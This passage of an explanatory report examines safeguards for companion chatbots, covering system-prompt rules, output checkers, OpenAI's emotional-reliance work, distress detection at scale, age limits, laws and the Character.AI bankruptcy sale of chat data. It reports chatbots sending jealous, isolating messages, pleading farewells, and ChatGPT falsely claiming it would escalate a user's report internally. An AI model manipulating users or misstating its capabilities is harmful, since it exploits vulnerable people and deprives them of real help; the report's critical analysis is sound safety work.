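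### Instructions and training goals

The easiest safeguard to add is a few lines in the system prompt. A company could instruct every character to say nothing about a user's real relatives beyond what the user has written, and never to express resentment toward them. The model then has to distinguish a rival in the plot from the user's actual wife, which is hard when the user has put her in the story. The instruction can also conflict with a creator's description of a character as a "possessive girlfriend". Its effect also weakens, since chat models drift from their instructions within about eight rounds of conversation.

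A second model can check each reply before the app sends it and catch some of the manipulation that other safeguards miss. Suppose 5% of a character's replies are jealous and the check catches nine out of ten of them. One reply in 200 will still be jealous. Someone who gets ten replies a week will see two or three of these a year, while someone who gets 200 replies a day will see about one a day. The heaviest users are therefore the least protected, and a company that reports only the average failure rate will not notice.

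Changing the training goal affects every character at once and doesn't depend on the model retaining a rule. When Meta's researchers selected BlenderBot replies that were likely to get a joyful answer, unfriendly replies became rarer. Chai's test of a model that avoided unwanted replies suggests that a company can adopt a gentler goal without losing customers. But any goal based on users' reactions can go wrong as Meta's use of hearts did, and it can still harm a small group of users who react positively to harmful replies. A company would have to examine results for isolated or distressed users separately, and few companies ask users whether they are isolated or distressed.

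### OpenAI's work on emotional reliance

OpenAI has published the most detailed results for a safeguard of this kind. In the October 2025 post that estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, the company also reported signs of emotional reliance in about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. It defined emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

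With help from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI described what good replies look like and trained an updated version of GPT-5 to write them. In one of its examples, a user prefers talking to AI rather than to real people. The updated model thanks the user warmly and replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace it.

| How OpenAI measured the change | Result for emotional reliance |
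|---|---|
| Estimate from ordinary use | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines |
| Automated grading of difficult conversations | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% for the earlier GPT-5 |
| Experts' grading of difficult conversations | 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |

The experts' figure is the smallest and probably the most trustworthy, because people, not another model, judged those replies. Even so, the experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the topics they graded. The improvement has some outside support. The MIT lab that ran the month-long ChatGPT trial also found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

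These tests all grade the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether attached users went on to phone a friend more often or just felt rebuffed and moved to another app. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, which may matter more in the long run than any one update. Companies that make companion apps would find this work harder to copy, because they sell the attachment that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

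### Goodbyes and breaks

A neutral goodbye is easy to write and test. A company can send its chatbot a few thousand farewells and count the replies that plead, question or ignore the user. Flourish gave no such replies in the Harvard audit, which shows that a companion can pass. But the chatbot has to recognise indirect farewells, such as "my wife's just got home". Answering a suicide note with "Have a calm and peaceful day" would be a more dangerous failure, so the chatbot has to check for distress before it gives a polite farewell.

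After the MIT trial linked heavy use with worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company took up the idea months later, once it was clear how severely some users had been affected. The trial was weak evidence that long sessions cause harm, but it was reasonable to try break reminders anyway because they are easy to add and harm hardly anyone.

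There seems to be no published trial of whether such reminders help companion users, and some reason to doubt that they do, because the earlier text in a conversation influences a model's later replies. When Microsoft limited Bing's chatbot to five turns per session in 2023, each new session began without the text that had led to the model's bad replies. A reminder leaves the earlier text in place, so a user who dismisses the reminder or returns after a break continues the same conversation, with the chatbot's jealous messages still in it.

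An app could clear the old text after a break, but the companion would then be unable to use what the user had told it an hour earlier. A user who is attached to the companion might feel they had lost it.

### Noticing distress and sending people to help

Before 2026, the main public tests of how ChatGPT handled distressed teenagers had discouraging results. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about topics such as self-harm and drugs. Education Week (2025) reports that more than half of 1,200 replies were harmful, and that 47% of the harmful ones led to a follow-up message encouraging further harmful behaviour. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT also frequently gave helpful information, such as a crisis line. The group wrote its prompts in advance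 to look for failures, so the rate of harmful replies doesn't describe ordinary teenagers' chats.

OpenAI has since made a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, and has promised to alert parents when a linked teenager appears to be in serious danger. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested these protections in October 2026 and found that they weren't working as promised, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas. One failure concerned the alerts, which the Los Angeles Times covered under the headline *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

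A model can detect a suicidal message and respond to it well, but the alert may still never reach anyone. Testers therefore have to check every step from detection to the alert's arrival on the parent's phone.

A chatbot may also mislead users about how their reports are escalated. Allan Brooks, a Canadian man, spent about three weeks in May 2025 in conversations in which ChatGPT built up his belief that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress automatically triggered a moderation flag. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, calls these false promises. A user who believes them has less reason to look for help. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed more than a million words of the chats, recommends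 that companies not let their products mislead users about what the products can do.

A referral can also fail because of how the chatbot makes it. Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot she has used for two years that she wants to die, and it replies with a helpline number and "I can't discuss this." She found this hard to say and has told no one else, so after such a cold reply she may not mention it again. A better reply would continue the conversation, ask whether she is safe now, and help her choose a person to contact, perhaps by drafting the first message. Clinicians generally advise responding to suicidal disclosures with this kind of steady attention, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of reply in a trial with companion users.

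Ending the chat makes more sense for some dangers than for others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence against others. Continuing such a conversation could help the user prepare an attack. But ending a chat in which a suicidal person is confiding removes a source of support when they most need it.

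### Too many chats to read

Detecting danger does little to protect users if no one acts on it. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but did not intervene. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. In both cases, software could recognise the problem, but the conversation continued.

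Part of the reason is scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content. One member, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as though she was reading people's diaries for a living.

Hiring more reviewers would not solve this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which would be a good result. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million.

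| | Users | Flagged each week |
|---|---|---|
| Show signs of suicidal planning | 1,200,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Show no such signs | 798,800,000 | 7,988,000 |

Only about one flagged user in eight is at risk. At five minutes each, checking every flagged user would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. A company can raise the detector's threshold to flag fewer people, but it will then miss more of those at risk. Small companion apps have fewer reviewers as well as fewer chats to check.

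People outside the company can report what it misses, but reporting has been unreliable too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* covers harmful ChatGPT replies reported to the company in 2025.

Monitoring for distress also misses most manipulative messages. "She doesn't understand you like I do" contains no words that would trigger a suicide detector, and the user who receives it may be cheerful. To find such messages, a company would have to scan the chatbot's messages for pressure and hostility towards relatives. This would be easier in one respect, because the company can withhold a bad reply without deciding whether to call anyone.

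### Age limits and sudden endings

Character.AI made the most drastic change of any large companion app. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop under-18s from talking to its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered that limit until the ban took effect in late November.

The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against Character.AI notes that the ban covered only open-ended chat, so minors could still use other features, including a new one called Stories. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general described the limits as voluntary and incomplete and warned that a buyer of the company could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

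An age limit also works only if the company knows how old its users are. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 gets the adult version unless the company checks documents or estimates age from behaviour, and both methods are sometimes wrong. Stricter checks require adults to prove their age to a company that holds their private conversations.

There appear to be no published figures on how Character.AI's teenage users fared after the change. They may have seen more of their friends or moved to an app with fewer protections. Replika users' distress in 2023 is some reason to think a few took it badly. The gradual reduction was a sensible precaution, though a month is not long for someone who has talked to a character every night for a year.

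Adult users also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so strongly that the company restored the model for paying users within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT the following February, this time with about two weeks' notice. To avoid a similar reaction, a company could remove a companion's harmful behavior while keeping its name, memories and general manner.

### What the laws require

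The laws that apply to companion chatbots differ a great deal in what they regulate.

| Measure | Starts | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques, and no exploiting of certain vulnerabilities, where this distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | A notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours; a protocol for suicidal messages |
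| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | A notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; a published suicide protocol; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors |
| Washington State's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Notices and a suicide protocol; for minors, a ban on listed manipulative techniques |

New York's law would not have prevented either of Eliza's best-known remarks about Pierre's family. The law requires a notice, "You are not talking to a human", but an app could display it directly above "I feel that you love me more than her" and still comply. Pierre already knew he was not talking to a human, as he had told his wife that Eliza was just a chatbot. The law's duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service might have helped him later, once he wrote that he wanted to die.

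SB 243 has the same gap. An early draft would have barred companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals and from encouraging people to use them more, which could have covered some clingy farewells. Legislators removed this ban before the bill passed. The final law lets people who are injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a jealous message is not in itself a violation. From July 2027, companies must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure is hard to interpret because it can rise when detection improves or when more users are in crisis.

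The EU's ban is the only one of the four that could apply to a chatbot's jealous message to an adult. It covers techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Companies can't avoid liability just by showing that they meant no harm, and fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. If a chatbot repeatedly told a lonely man that his wife despised him and he left her, a regulator could argue that the chatbot was deceptive and led him to leave.

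But the regulator would have to prove each step, including significant harm and a decision the man would not otherwise have made. The ban also refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques. Ani's launch prompt, which included an instruction to be extremely jealous, would be useful evidence of purpose. If a model produced a false report of a death by chance, that would be much harder to bring under this wording. The separate rule on vulnerabilities covers age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. It could protect someone with a serious mental illness, but recent grief or an unhappy marriage may not be covered.

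Washington's bill comes closest to describing the messages chatbots send. Its list of manipulative techniques includes simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, and promoting isolation from family or friends. It would cover both "Please don't leave, I need you!" and repeated attempts to turn a user against their sister. But this part of the bill protects only minors, so it would not have covered Pierre or Carlos. It also might not cover a single false statement that a relative had died, unless the statement served to isolate the user.

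Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further and applied to adults as well. They prohibited emotional manipulation and services that damage users' relationships with others, required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and barred providers from obstructing users who want to leave. The wording is broad enough to cover chatbots that express jealousy, but it also gives officials a great deal of discretion over what people may read, especially because the same draft restricted content for political reasons.

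### What regulators have done

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, the largest known penalty against a companion app. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had given them an inadequate privacy policy and had not checked their ages. It had first intervened over risks to vulnerable people, but it acted under privacy law, which covered how Luka handled data, so the decision sets no standard for what companion chatbots may say to users.

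In the United States, AEI's *Suicides, settlements, and unresolved chatbot issues* lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and state lawsuits alongside private lawsuits. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters and test for harm to children. This kind of inquiry doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but companies must answer, and their answers could include the training goals and test results that outside researchers have had to guess at. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states have since subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users.

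Australia's eSafety Commissioner used a similar power on smaller apps. In October 2025 it required the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children, and it published findings in March 2026. Outsiders learned only through the regulator's questions that Chai did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm, even though its founders had shown reporters a warning that did so in 2023. Either the company had dropped the warning or the warning had never worked as the public assumed.

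Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the app lacked parental controls and adequate filters, and so exposed children to chats about violence, sexual assault and self-harm without their parents' knowledge. He also challenges the app's human-like design. General consumer protection law can cover more than a law about notices, because a state can argue that a design is unfair or deceptive even if no statute mentions a tactic such as jealousy. But companies don't know in advance which designs are illegal.

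### Character.AI's chats go on sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, less than a year after Kentucky sued it. A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits. It generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but the state has to wait with other creditors for any money.

The filing also raised the question of who would get users' conversations, which safety rules had barely addressed. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the proposed sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, linked to profiles and IP addresses. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as friends, therapists and physicians. The data also included the risk scores that the company had assigned to flagged users, so records made to protect people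 could be sold too.

The legal dispute was over what the company had promised users about their data. Its privacy policy told them, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). But the policy also allowed the company to disclose certain information in connection with a "sale of company assets" (ConductAtlas, *Character.ai Privacy Policy*). The company argued that this clause permitted the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). Lawyers may find the two clauses compatible, but a teenager confiding in a "therapist" character probably did not expect a stranger to buy the transcript.

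Forty state attorneys general set nine conditions on user data for any sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that Character.AI's 48-page contract form contained none of them. The states later objected that the leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. That firm had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and its backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale.

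The pressure seems to have had some effect. When Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* stated that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users. That leaves roughly 19 million adult accounts, some of which must belong to children who gave a false age. The company describes the buyer as committed to its safety and privacy standards, which is weaker than a binding term. The court can still impose binding terms at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and could also require the new owner to keep the limits on minors.

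### Objections to stricter rules

Many adults like dramatic companions and resent the idea of a regulator choosing their fiction. This is a good argument against banning jealous characters, but a much weaker one against a rule that the jealousy must stop when the user asks or must stay within the plot. Carlos signed up for a flirtatious girlfriend and later told it that he no longer wanted that. A companion that respected his request would have given him more choice. Such a rule would disadvantage users who want the boundary between story and life to blur, but they could choose that explicitly and change their minds later.

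Privacy is a harder problem, because detecting danger requires a person or a program to read the chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Someone who fears a police visit may stop confiding in anything. By its own count, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown.

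Sophie Rottenberg took her own life after months of confiding in ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her best friend found the nearly 1,800-page conversation on her laptop months after her death. An alert might have saved her, or knowing that one was possible might have kept her from confiding at all, and nobody can tell which from a single case. Companies can still do much without having employees read users' messages. Better character instructions, gentler training goals and neutral goodbyes all change what the chatbot writes.

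In the United States, free speech law limits what legislators can require. Judge Conway declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, so companies can still argue that it is. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts more readily than bans on certain messages, which helps explain why state laws rely so heavily on notices. A rule against "expressing jealousy" might well fail in court because it would single out a kind of content. A rule against obstructing customers who try to leave a paid service looks more like ordinary consumer protection, though a company could still object that it dictates what a character says.

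Strict rules could also take away support that helps people. NPR cites surveys in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health, as did up to 1 in 5 teenagers and young adults. The Nation (2025) describes young people who turn to ChatGPT because they can't afford therapy. If fear of lawsuits leads companies to shut down every sad conversation, these users will lose an imperfect source of support and may get nothing in its place. Some will move to openly available models, which anyone can run at home without safeguards.

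In the experiments on loneliness, people benefited because they felt heard. A chatbot can listen to someone without sending manipulative messages, such as a claim that his brother only wants his money. This is a reason to aim rules at those messages rather than at emotional conversation in general.
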